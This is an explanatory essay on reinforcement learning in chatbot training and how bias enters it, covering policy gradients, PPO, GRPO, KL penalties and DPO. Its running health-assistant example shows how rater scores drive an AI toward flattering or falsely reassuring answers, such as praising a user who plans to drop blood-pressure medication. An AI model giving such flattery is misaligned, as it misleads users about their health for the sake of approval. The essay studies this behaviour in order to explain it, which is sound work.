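# Bias in reinforcement learning, and whether training algorithms can secure ethical behaviour

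## What does reinforcement learning optimise, and what does "bias" mean here?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a score for each attempt, and adjusts to earn higher scores. Engineers have used it to play board games, control robots and cool data centres. It is also now a standard late stage in training chatbots, where the score often represents how much people like an answer. The method is good at raising the score, but whether a higher score means better conduct depends on where the score comes from. Arguments about "bias" in these systems often become confused because the word covers several different faults.

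### An assistant that answers health questions

Suppose an AI assistant answers health questions from the public, and a panel of raters scores each answer between 0 and 1. The assistant is the agent, the thing that acts. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) point out in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the word "agent" implies only that the designers do not choose the actions directly, not that the system is aware or responsible. The state is the agent's situation, here the question. The action is the answer, and the reward is the raters' score. The policy, π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In a modern system, the policy is a neural network with billions of adjustable parameters.

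Many tasks run over several steps, so the quantity of interest is the return: the sum of the rewards over a whole episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The objective is the expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over everything that could happen when the agent follows π. Training searches for the policy with the highest J. The formula is usually simpler for chatbots. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompt is the state, the complete answer is a single action, the whole answer gets one score, and there is no discounting. J is then the average score of the policy's answers to the training prompts.

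Suppose someone asks whether a three-day headache needs a doctor. The policy gives a reassuring answer 70% of the time, and raters score that answer at 0.9. The rest of the time it gives a cautious answer that asks about warning signs, which they score at 0.6. J is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. A policy that always reassures gets 0.9, so training pushes towards reassurance. If the cautious answer is the medically sound one, the advice gets worse as J rises, because J depends only on the raters' scores.

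Nothing in J refers to ethics. Murphy (2024) writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the whole approach relies on the user to define the reward. The reward scores the action that the agent took but does not specify what the right one would have been. Practical versions of J often subtract a KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, not whether its behaviour is right or wrong. Ethical content can therefore enter through the reward, any limits that the designers add, or the policy with which training starts.

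### The stages of training, and two sources of reward

That starting policy comes from pretraining, which teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show that this objective gives every token the same weight whatever its quality, so a quack remedy counts as much as a safety notice. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was" gave the right name, then went on to governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

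In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but on a much smaller set of example answers that people have chosen for it to imitate. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage differs from the earlier ones because the model improves on its own outputs instead of fitting fixed targets. An answer that the model never produces therefore never receives a score.

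Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, can use far less compute than pretraining. Lambert puts it at 147,000 GPU hours for DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Reinforcement learning's share has grown since. Even so, it mostly works with what the model has already learned, and a trained model's behaviour may owe as much to the pretraining text and the demonstrations as to the reward.

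The reward usually comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. The other source is an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a final number matches the known solution. Developers choose according to the task. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning stage used only automatic checks, because every prompt had an unambiguous test of correctness and a learned reward model would only have added noise. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a reward model for open-ended quality, where no such test exists. It also notes that none of its earlier stages explicitly evaluated final answers for harmful content.

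Rewarding the health assistant mostly requires judgement. A program can check that a dose is within the permitted range, but not whether an answer was honest about uncertainty or kind to a frightened person. The reward for most of what people mean by ethical behaviour is somebody's opinion or a model's prediction of that opinion.

### Three things called bias

*Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) classifies the different uses of "bias" in the field. Three of these uses matter for reinforcement learning.

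Estimator bias is a systematic difference between the quantity an algorithm computes and the one it is meant to estimate. Training has to estimate J from a sample of scored answers, and an estimator is unbiased if its errors average out to zero. Suppose two answers are both worth exactly 0.5, and each is measured with an error that is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1. An algorithm that keeps the higher measurement records 0.6 three times out of four and 0.4 once, for an average of 0.55 instead of 0.5. The textbook term for this overestimate is maximisation bias, and it does not involve discrimination against anyone.

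Social bias is systematic and unjustified favour or disfavour towards groups, opinions or values. For example, raters are socially biased if they score "this is probably anxiety" more highly when the patient with chest pain is a woman. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) takes up Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's distinction between bias in the statistician's value-neutral sense and "bias of moral import", which they equate with unfair discrimination. Better statistics does not automatically remove the moral kind. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) observes that a sample can represent a society accurately and still carry that society's historical inequalities into the decisions people base on it.

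Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the true reward, which would score exactly what the designers want, and the proxy reward, the measurable stand-in used in training. Health advice offers a well-documented example. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 patient questions from a telemedicine site and asked four physicians to judge the answers. They then showed lay participants doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers without naming the source. Participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and easier to understand (4.56 out of 5 against 4.32). The model is old, so its error rate means little now, but the finding is about how readers judge answers. No one trained a model on these ratings, but doing so would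 reward inaccurate advice roughly as much as a doctor's.

These three faults are independent, in the sense that any of them can occur without the others. The case that matters most for ethics is an algorithm with no estimator bias that faithfully optimises a prejudiced reward. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, supply the mathematics for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. They first suppose that the rewards carry random noise with an average of zero. The estimated gradient, the direction in which to change the policy, is then still correct on average, and the extra scatter shrinks as the number of trials K grows. Next they add a systematic error b to the reward. If g is the gradient of the true objective and B the expected total of the errors, the estimate now averages g + ∇B, where ∇B is the gradient of B. Its mean squared error as an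 estimate of g is

variance / K + ‖∇B‖²

More data drives the first term towards zero and leaves the second untouched.

In the chest-pain case, suppose the policy recommends urgent care with probability p and suggests anxiety otherwise, and that fair scores for these answers would be 0.8 and 0.3. The slope of J with respect to p is the difference between the two scores, +0.5, so training raises p. If the raters add 0.6 to the score of the anxiety answer whenever the patient is a woman, the slope for women becomes 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and training lowers p for them. The estimator is still an unbiased estimator of the slope of the objective that the raters supplied. Ten times as many of these ratings would make the estimate more precise, but the slope would still be negative. Marking every answer down by 0.2 would do no harm, because the difference between the scores would stay the same.

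An algorithm also cannot tell from the reward which part of it is prejudiced. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on correcting for rater bias, splits each rater's bias into a part that all raters share and a personal deviation from it. The personal part depends on who is rating, which the policy never observes, so no policy can reproduce it. The shared part depends only on the question and the answer, so the reward can include it in the same way that it includes genuine merit.

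Misspecification and social bias can also occur separately. The readers in the study by Shekar and colleagues rewarded inaccurate advice without prejudice against any group. If an insurer wanted its assistant to discourage claims from one ethnic group, and wrote a reward that did this, the system would be socially biased but the reward would not be misspecified, because it would match what the designers wanted.

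Independence does not rule out one fault causing another, and researchers disagree about whether bias can come from the algorithm as well as the data. In 2020 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said of a face-sharpening tool that had turned Barack Obama into a white man that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Stinson replies that a neutral rule can itself discriminate once someone applies it to a particular task. In her example, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020, then ran short of teachers for the classes at the end of the list. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start. Correcting the data could not have fixed this. Stinson's argument seems right, so it is worth checking whom a technical flaw in a training algorithm affects, though not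 every technical flaw is a moral one. Hellström and colleagues conclude that bias in the process of building a model may or may not influence the model's eventual social bias, and that the influence is sometimes good.

### What it would take to secure ethical behaviour

To secure ethical behaviour through training is to make it dependable, which is more than making it common. Three conditions would have to hold:

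1. The algorithm finds a policy that scores well.
2. The score ranks policies as ethics would.
3. The behaviour holds outside training.

Training can fail to find a high-scoring policy even when the reward is correct. Murphy describes sparse reward, where almost every action earns zero and the agent rarely learns anything from an attempt. A health assistant would face this problem if it earned a reward only when a patient's recovery later confirmed its advice.

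The condition on ranking applies to whole policies, so a scale can rank every pair of answers correctly and still fail it. Suppose that a good answer has an ethical value of +1, a bland one 0 and a fatal one −1,000, while raters score them +1, 0 and −1. Both scales rank the answers in the same order. A policy that is good 90% of the time and fatal 10% of the time averages 0.8 on the raters' scale and −99.1 on the ethical one. A policy that is always bland averages 0 on both, so the dangerous policy wrongly ranks above it on the raters' scale.

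A prior question is whether ethics yields a ranking that a single number can express. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions a set of goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward cannot represent options that cannot be compared, or values that share no common scale. For example, the view that no amount of convenience could offset a breach of a patient's confidence is hard to express as one number.

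Whittlestone and colleagues note that most machine-learning research assumes that a model will receive the same kind of data in use as in training. Their example is a robot arm that learns to place one type of object on a factory line and would most likely fail if the object changed. The public will bring a health assistant cases that differ from its training data, such as rare diseases, long and distressed conversations, and questions asked on behalf of someone else.

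A model might behave well even if one of these conditions fails, for instance because pretraining gave it good habits that training on a poor reward didn't change. That would be luck, and nothing in the training would ensure that the good behaviour lasted.

Claims to have met a condition also differ in strength. A guarantee holds in every case that its assumptions cover. Murphy sets out a guarantee that value iteration, a method for small problems whose rules are fully known, converges on the optimal values through repeated updates. This guarantee covers the search for a high-scoring policy but not the other two conditions. A guarantee can also be true but nearly useless. Timor and colleagues proved a limit on how much errors in a learned reward and a learned model of the environment can distort a policy's estimated return. The limit held in all 525 of their test configurations, but at the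 median it was about 65 times larger than the actual error.

A probabilistic bound allows exceptions but limits how often they occur. If testers draw 3,000 questions at random and find no harmful answers, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. This holds only for questions from the same pool, and only if the testers can recognise harm. At a million questions a day, a rate below 0.1% could still mean almost a thousand harmful answers.

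An empirical improvement is a better result on the cases that someone measured. Lambert reports that OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, went from an average of 35 to 48 on popular benchmarks when its developers changed only the training after pretraining. A gain like that can be large and real without showing how the model will answer a question unlike any in the benchmarks.

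## How do policy gradients and PPO change behaviour?

Policy-gradient algorithms make high-scoring answers more likely through thousands of small adjustments to the network's parameters. The only information they use about an answer is its score and the probability that the policy assigned to it.

A user with high blood pressure tells the health assistant from earlier that they plan to swap their prescribed tablets for herbal tea, and asks for an opinion. A frank answer explains why this is risky, and a flattering one praises the user for taking charge. Raters score the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.6. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that these are the only possible answers and that the policy starts by giving each half the time, so the expected reward J is 0.5.

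### From scores to a direction

A policy with parameters θ produces answer y with probability π(y), and that answer receives score r(y). The expected score is J = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over every possible answer, and its gradient with respect to θ is Σ r(y) ∇π(y). A real model has far too many possible answers to compute this sum. Sampling answers from the policy can't estimate the gradient in this form either, because the sum is not an average over the answers the policy produces.

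A piece of school calculus turns it into one. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇log π, and substituting this gives

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so the algorithm can estimate it by sampling some answers, multiplying each answer's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and taking the mean. This is the REINFORCE estimator. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so the calculation doesn't need a formula for the raters' opinions or an explanation of why they hold them.

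The same identity works over many steps. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models fit this scheme exactly. If each token counts as an action, the next state is the text so far with the new token added, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A single score for a whole answer can therefore raise or lower the probability of every token in it.

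In the example, the network produces a logit for each answer, a raw number that it converts into a probability by taking exponentials and dividing by their total. Both logits start at zero. Writing the frank logit first, ∇log π is (−0.5, +0.5) for the flattering answer and (+0.5, −0.5) for the frank one. The gradient of J is then

0.5 × 0.6 × (−0.5, +0.5) + 0.5 × 0.4 × (+0.5, −0.5) = (−0.05, +0.05)

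One step of size 1 moves the logits to −0.05 and +0.05, which makes flattery 52.5% likely. About 33 such steps take it past 90%, and about 270 take it past 99%. The gradient on the flattering logit is 0.2 × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of flattery, so progress slows as p approaches 1 but never reverses. If the raters had preferred flattery by only 0.02, training would have taken ten times as long but still made flattery nearly certain.

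### Baselines, advantages and the critic

Those figures average over both answers, whereas a real update uses only a sample. If the one sampled answer is frank, the update is 0.4 × (+0.5, −0.5) = (+0.2, −0.2), which makes frankness more likely even though it scored below average. Every score here is positive, so the algorithm reinforces whichever answer it samples. Flattery becomes more likely on average only because its updates are larger, and this average change is much smaller than the variation between samples.

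Subtracting the average score of 0.5 from each reward fixes this. A sampled flattering answer now contributes +0.1 × (−0.5, +0.5), and a sampled frank answer contributes −0.1 × (+0.5, −0.5). Both equal (−0.05, +0.05), the exact gradient. Real problems are more complicated, but subtracting a sensible baseline usually removes a lot of noise.

Subtracting a baseline b does not change the expected gradient. The subtracted term is b × E[∇log π], which equals b × Σ ∇π. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action. For the same reason, the algorithm can leave out rewards that arrived before an action when it calculates how strongly to reinforce that action.

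The usual baseline is the value V(s), the policy's expected return from state s. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a there, the advantage is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Nobody knows V in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it. The critic makes it possible to judge an action before the episode ends, by comparing its prediction before the action with the reward received plus its prediction afterwards:

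δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the critic is wrong, so is δ. Waiting for the actual return avoids that error, but the return also carries the luck of everything that happened later. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a blend of the two:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ ranges from 0 to 1. When λ is 0, the estimate relies on the critic's next prediction. When λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus V(sₜ).

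Suppose the assistant first asks about symptoms, for no reward, and then gives advice that raters score. The critic correctly values the start of the conversation at 0.5. It values the point after the question at 0.6, but conversations that reach that point score 0.8 on average, so the true advantage of asking is 0.3. With no discounting and λ = 0, the estimated advantage is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 every time, and more conversations won't correct it while the critic stays wrong. With λ = 1, the estimate averages 0.3 but varies as much as the final scores do. With λ = 0.5, it averages 0.2.

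This is estimator bias, and here it makes asking questions seem less valuable than it is. Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than noise because it can lead an algorithm to settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. They accepted some bias because the unbiased alternative can need far more samples.

A reward model scores only complete answers, so PPO relies on the critic to divide the credit among the hundreds of tokens in a chatbot's answer. Shen and colleagues describe the standard arrangement, in which the last token receives the score and PPO uses the critic's predictions to assign credit to earlier ones. They add that the critic has to be about as large as the policy and becomes unreliable when rewards are sparse.

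When researchers have measured the value and gradient estimates, they have found them rough. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, studied small networks that controlled simulated robots. On one walking task, the critic's values were off by about 50%. On a harder task, they compared gradients from the usual batch of about 2,000 state-action pairs with a near-exact gradient from ten million pairs. The correlation was weak, and sometimes zero or negative. The agents still improved, though they earned almost ten times less reward without any baseline. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) attributes most of the lead of modern methods over the plain policy gradient to better-trained critics.

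### PPO and the clipped objective

The policy-gradient formula holds for answers sampled from the current policy. After one update, the batch is strictly out of date because the policy has changed. Throwing it away would waste the large amount of computation used to generate the answers. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO as a way to take several steps on each batch.

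To reuse old data, PPO weights each action by the ratio ρ = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s), where π_old is the policy that produced the batch. If an answer is now 1.24 times as likely as it was when the algorithm sampled it, its advantage counts 1.24 times. Pushing up the average of ρÂ over and over on one batch can take the policy far from the data behind the advantages, so PPO maximises a clipped version:

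L(θ) = E[ min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ) ]

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and ε is often 0.2. Training then runs in cycles:

1. Freeze a copy of the policy and sample a batch of answers from it, recording their scores and probabilities.
2. Estimate the advantages with the critic and hold them fixed.
3. Go through the batch several times in small random portions, adjusting the policy to raise L and the critic to predict returns better.
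4. Discard the batch and start again from the updated policy.

Suppose that during step 3 the probability of the flattering answer has risen from 50% to 62%, a ratio of 1.24, and that of the frank answer has fallen from 50% to 38%, a ratio of 0.76. Suppose also that a third answer, to a different prompt, has become 1.24 times as likely although it scored badly.

| Answer | Advantage | Ratio | ρÂ | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Gradient |
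|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | +0.1 | 1.24 | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.120 | None |
| Frank | −0.1 | 0.76 | −0.076 | −0.080 | −0.080 | None |
| Bad answer, now likelier | −0.1 | 1.24 | −0.124 | −0.120 | −0.124 | Lowers its probability |

In the first two rows, the smaller term is a constant, so its gradient is zero and it stops changing the policy. In the last row, the smaller term still depends on ρ, so training continues to correct the mistake. Taking the minimum therefore leaves out the effect of a large change in ρ when it would improve the objective, but includes it when it would make the objective worse.

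The clip range is centred on the policy at the start of the current cycle, not on the original model. If flattery climbs to 60% in one cycle, the next cycle rewards further increases up to 72%, and the one after that up to 86.4%. The next upper limit would be 1.2 × 86.4%, which exceeds 100%, so clipping no longer limits the flattering answer. PPO's clipping therefore slows the policy's shift towards the answer raters prefer, but does not change which answer it ends up favouring.

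Clipping also doesn't enforce a limit within a cycle. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that every ratio equals 1 when a cycle begins, so the first step matches a step on the unclipped objective, and its length depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the slope. In the example, a first step of size 10 would take flattery from 50% to 73%, a ratio of 1.46. Both gradients would then be zero, so nothing in that batch would bring the policy back.

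Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, found a further reason. All the answers share one set of parameters, so an update driven by the rest of the batch can push an answer already outside the range further out. On simulated control tasks, the conditions for this held in 25% to 45% of samples. With ε at 0.2, ratios above 4 appeared on almost every task. Wang, He and colleagues also proved that keeping the sampled action's ratio within range would not be enough to limit the change in the policy, because the probabilities of the other actions could still change without limit.

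The evidence on how much clipping contributes is mixed. In the original experiments, on seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version that used a penalty on policy change instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39 because of a very poor result on one task. Engstrom and colleagues later removed the clipping but tuned the details that accompany PPO in standard code, such as reward scaling and the initial weights. On a hopping task, this version scored 2,371, against 2,513 for full PPO and 2,142 for PPO with clipping but none of those details. Some control over step size is clearly necessary, but clipping is only one way to get it. Although these results come from small networks and may not carry over to language models in detail,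 the logic of the objective does, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes clipping as removing an incentive and only approximating a constraint.

### Replacing the critic with a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the ratio and the clipping but drops the critic. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score relative to the group:

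Âᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The scores of two frank and two flattering answers have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. Lambert explains that GRPO saves the memory a critic would occupy, but usually needs many more answers per prompt because comparing them is its only source of information. Dividing by the standard deviation and by answer length also introduces biases. In the example, training still favours flattery, because flattering answers score above the group's average.

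### The KL penalty and where training ends

What can keep the policy from going all the way to flattery is a penalty for leaving the reference model, the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalised objective is

E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own answers, and β sets the price. The KL term is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. In the usual PPO set-up, each token pays its share of the penalty as a deduction from the reward. GRPO normally subtracts the penalty from the objective as a separate term.

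This objective has an exact solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives it by rearranging the objective as

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and divides by Z.

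With β = 0.1 and a 50–50 reference, the frank answer gets a weight of 0.5 × e⁴ ≈ 27 and the flattering one 0.5 × e⁶ ≈ 202, so the trained policy flatters 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues' survey of post-training gives the gradient of this objective, which shows why training stops there. It is the ordinary policy gradient with r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of the reward. At 88%, this quantity is 0.6 minus a penalty of about 0.057 for the flattering answer, and 0.4 plus a bonus of about 0.143 for the frank answer, which is now rarer than in the reference. Both come to 0.543, so neither answer has an advantage. If flattery rose to 95%, the frank answer would have the higher value and training would reduce flattery again.

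The outcome depends on the starting point and on the gap between the scores divided by β. With β = 1, the policy would end up flattering 55% of the time, and with β = 0.05, 98%. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as β falls towards zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the reference can produce. With β = 0.1, a reference that flattered only 10% of the time would lead to a policy that flattered 45% of the time, while one that never flattered would stay at zero. Had the raters preferred frankness by the same margin, the policy would have ended up frank 88% of the time and flattering 12%.

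*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence, so the reward reweights what the model learned in pretraining rather than replacing it. The formula is the same for human preferences and automatic checks, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, though PPO and GRPO only approximate this solution. The derivation also assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to its answers to each prompt. But a real network shares its parameters across prompts, so changing its answers about herbal tea may also change its answers about vaccines.

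Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution in reverse. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and the unknown Z cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or a critic. If the pairs imply the same reward gap of 0.2 between flattery and frankness, and β is still 0.1, the target policy still flatters 88% of the time. DPO removes some sources of error, but it doesn't remove the raters' preference for flattery.

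### What is proved about PPO

For years PPO had little theory behind it. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, supplied a convergence proof in February 2026 that covers the reuse of reshuffled data, which earlier proofs had left out. They treat each cycle as one true policy-gradient step followed by several approximate ones, whose directions come from what they call a surrogate gradient, g. The surrogate is exact at the start of the cycle. Later it goes wrong because it still relies on the situations that the old policy encountered and on the advantages of the old policy's actions. Their first theorem limits the error:

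|∇J(θ) − g(θ, θ_old)| ≤ R |θ − θ_old|

The error is at most a constant R times the distance the parameters have moved since sampling, so short cycles of small steps stay close to the true gradient.

From this they derive how well training does over C cycles of K steps each, with learning rate η. If the algorithm has exact surrogate gradients, the smallest squared gradient that it meets along the way satisfies

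min |∇J|² ≤ 2Δ₀/(ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6

Here Δ₀ is how far J starts below its best possible value, and G limits the size of a surrogate gradient. The first term shrinks with more cycles. The second comes from reusing data, so it vanishes when K = 1, and it shrinks as the learning rate falls. Another theorem covers the realistic case, in which the algorithm estimates gradients from samples. Its bound has two terms that neither more cycles nor smaller steps remove. One reflects sampling noise and falls as batches grow, and the other reflects the critic's error. The policy therefore approaches a point where the gradient of J is small, to within a margin set by those two errors.

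The proof needs several assumptions:

- The numbers of possible states and actions are finite, and episodes have a fixed maximum length.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The gradient of the log-probability has a maximum size and does not change abruptly as the parameters move.
- The advantage estimates stay within fixed limits, and their systematic error never exceeds a known amount.
- The learning rate is small enough.

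The assumption about advantages is the hardest to accept, given the critics that Ilyas and colleagues measured. Döring and colleagues call it undesirable but unavoidable in the current state of deep learning theory. The algorithm they analyse also differs a little from the usual one. It has no KL penalty, it keeps a discount factor that most code omits, and it drops the gradient whenever a ratio leaves the clip range, whatever the sign of the advantage. The bad answer in the last row of the table above would therefore receive no correction. Döring and colleagues describe the constants in their bounds as huge, and they intend the result to explain why PPO works, not to predict a training run.

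A small gradient also does not guarantee a high score. In the example without a KL penalty, the gradient on the flattering logit is 0.2 × p(1 − p), which is close to zero when flattery is near either 0% or 100%. A policy that is 99.9% frank has a gradient of about 0.0002 and would meet the theorem's criterion, although it is almost the worst policy available by the raters' scores. Even when every assumption holds, the theorem does not establish that PPO finds the policy that scores best.

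The theorem's only assumption about the reward is that it stays within limits. A reward of 1 for a fatal dose and 0 for a safe one meets this condition. In the frank-or-flattering example, swapping the two scores leaves the range of rewards and the starting gap Δ₀ unchanged, so the same guarantee applies whether training favours frankness or flattery.

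## What biases does the training algorithm add?

Training code rarely follows the exact gradient of the objective. Some departures reduce noise and others are unintended results of how the code was written, but any of them can produce a policy that the reward alone would not. Most known cases mainly waste computing power, although a few affect the advice people receive.

### The missing discount factor

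The exact gradient of J uses the discount factor γ to discount the rewards that follow an action, and also multiplies the whole term for an action at step t by γᵗ. Most code, including the usual versions of PPO, leaves out γᵗ. Philip Thomas drew attention to this in 2014, and in 2020 he and Chris Nota proved that the usual update is not the gradient of any objective, as Nota recounts in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022).

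A two-turn conversation shows why. A health assistant earns a reward of 1 if it asks about symptoms in the first turn and gives advice in the second, and nothing otherwise. Giving advice ends the conversation. Let p be the probability that it asks in the first turn, and q the probability that it asks again in the second. The reward comes in the second turn and is discounted once, so the expected discounted reward is J = γp(1 − q). The slope of J is γ(1 − q) with respect to p and −γp with respect to q. Dropping the factor γᵗ changes the slope for q to −p and leaves the slope for p unchanged. In any smooth function, the slope in p changes with q at the same rate as the slope in q changes with p. Here the two rates are −γ and −1, so no smooth function has these slopes unless γ = 1.

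Following such an update can lead to a worse policy. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2023) analyses a problem of this kind in which the policy can barely tell the two states apart, as happens when a network represents different situations in nearly the same way. If the assistant must ask with the same probability p in both turns, the return J = γp(1 − p) is highest at p = 0.5. The usual update stops where γ(1 − p) = p and achieves 4γ/(1 + γ)² of the best return. That is 89% when γ is 0.5 and 99.997% when γ is 0.99, so the loss in this example is serious only with heavy discounting.

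Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that the usual update, which leaves out γᵗ, still reaches the best return for tabular policies. These policies have separate parameters for every state, so leaving out γᵗ changes how fast each state's parameters move but not their direction. The proof assumes that every state can be a starting state and that the algorithm knows the expected update exactly. It does not cover neural networks, which share parameters across states. For more general policies, they proved that the error in the update's direction shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. In their experiments with small networks, the usual update sometimes learned faster than the corrected one.

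Nota reached a similar bound by treating the update as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. He also proved that this gradient tends to zero during training if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate and 1 − γ shrinks at least as fast. Chatbot training usually has no discounting, which removes the bias.

### Value estimates near the end of an episode

A critic that undervalues a situation biases the advantages, as in the earlier example of the assistant's question about symptoms. Generalised advantage estimation reduces this bias by averaging estimates that use rewards from different numbers of steps before relying on the critic. An estimate that uses k + 1 steps gets a weight of (1 − λ)λᵏ. These weights add up to 1 only if the episode never ends. Döring and colleagues noticed that standard code gives all the leftover weight to the estimate that uses the most steps,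 which they call tail-mass collapse.

With λ at 0.95 and ten steps left, the longest estimate should get a weight of about 3% but gets 63%. This estimate depends least on the critic but includes the random variation from all ten steps, so the extra weight adds mostly noise. Döring and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to 1 over the remaining steps, which gives the longest estimate about 8%. The rescaled version relies more on the critic, so it has more estimator bias but less noise.

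They tested this on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft task in which the actions just before touchdown are crucial. Averaged over 20 runs with standard settings, PPO with the repair reached high scores earlier and landed sooner than ordinary PPO. A version that counted the steps left until the 1,000-step time limit, rather than until the actual landing, did about as well as ordinary PPO. The repair's success means that reducing estimator bias is not always worthwhile, even if the only aim is a higher score.

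### Two divisions in GRPO

GRPO has no critic, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found two biases in its formula. The formula divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer.

Suppose the health assistant answers a dosage question eight times, and a program scores each answer 1 if the dose is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four answers are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If seven are right, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the one wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65. If the algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation, these advantages would be −0.5 and −0.875.

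The division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If a question's weight is measured by adding up the absolute values of its eight advantages, the division raises the weight of the question with seven right answers from 44% to 66% of that of the evenly split one.

If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p and the group is large, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards turns the gradient ∇p into ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Since 2 arcsin √p rises with p, training still favours the right answer to each question. The division matters when questions compete for the same parameters, because it changes how much accuracy training will give up on one question to gain accuracy on another.

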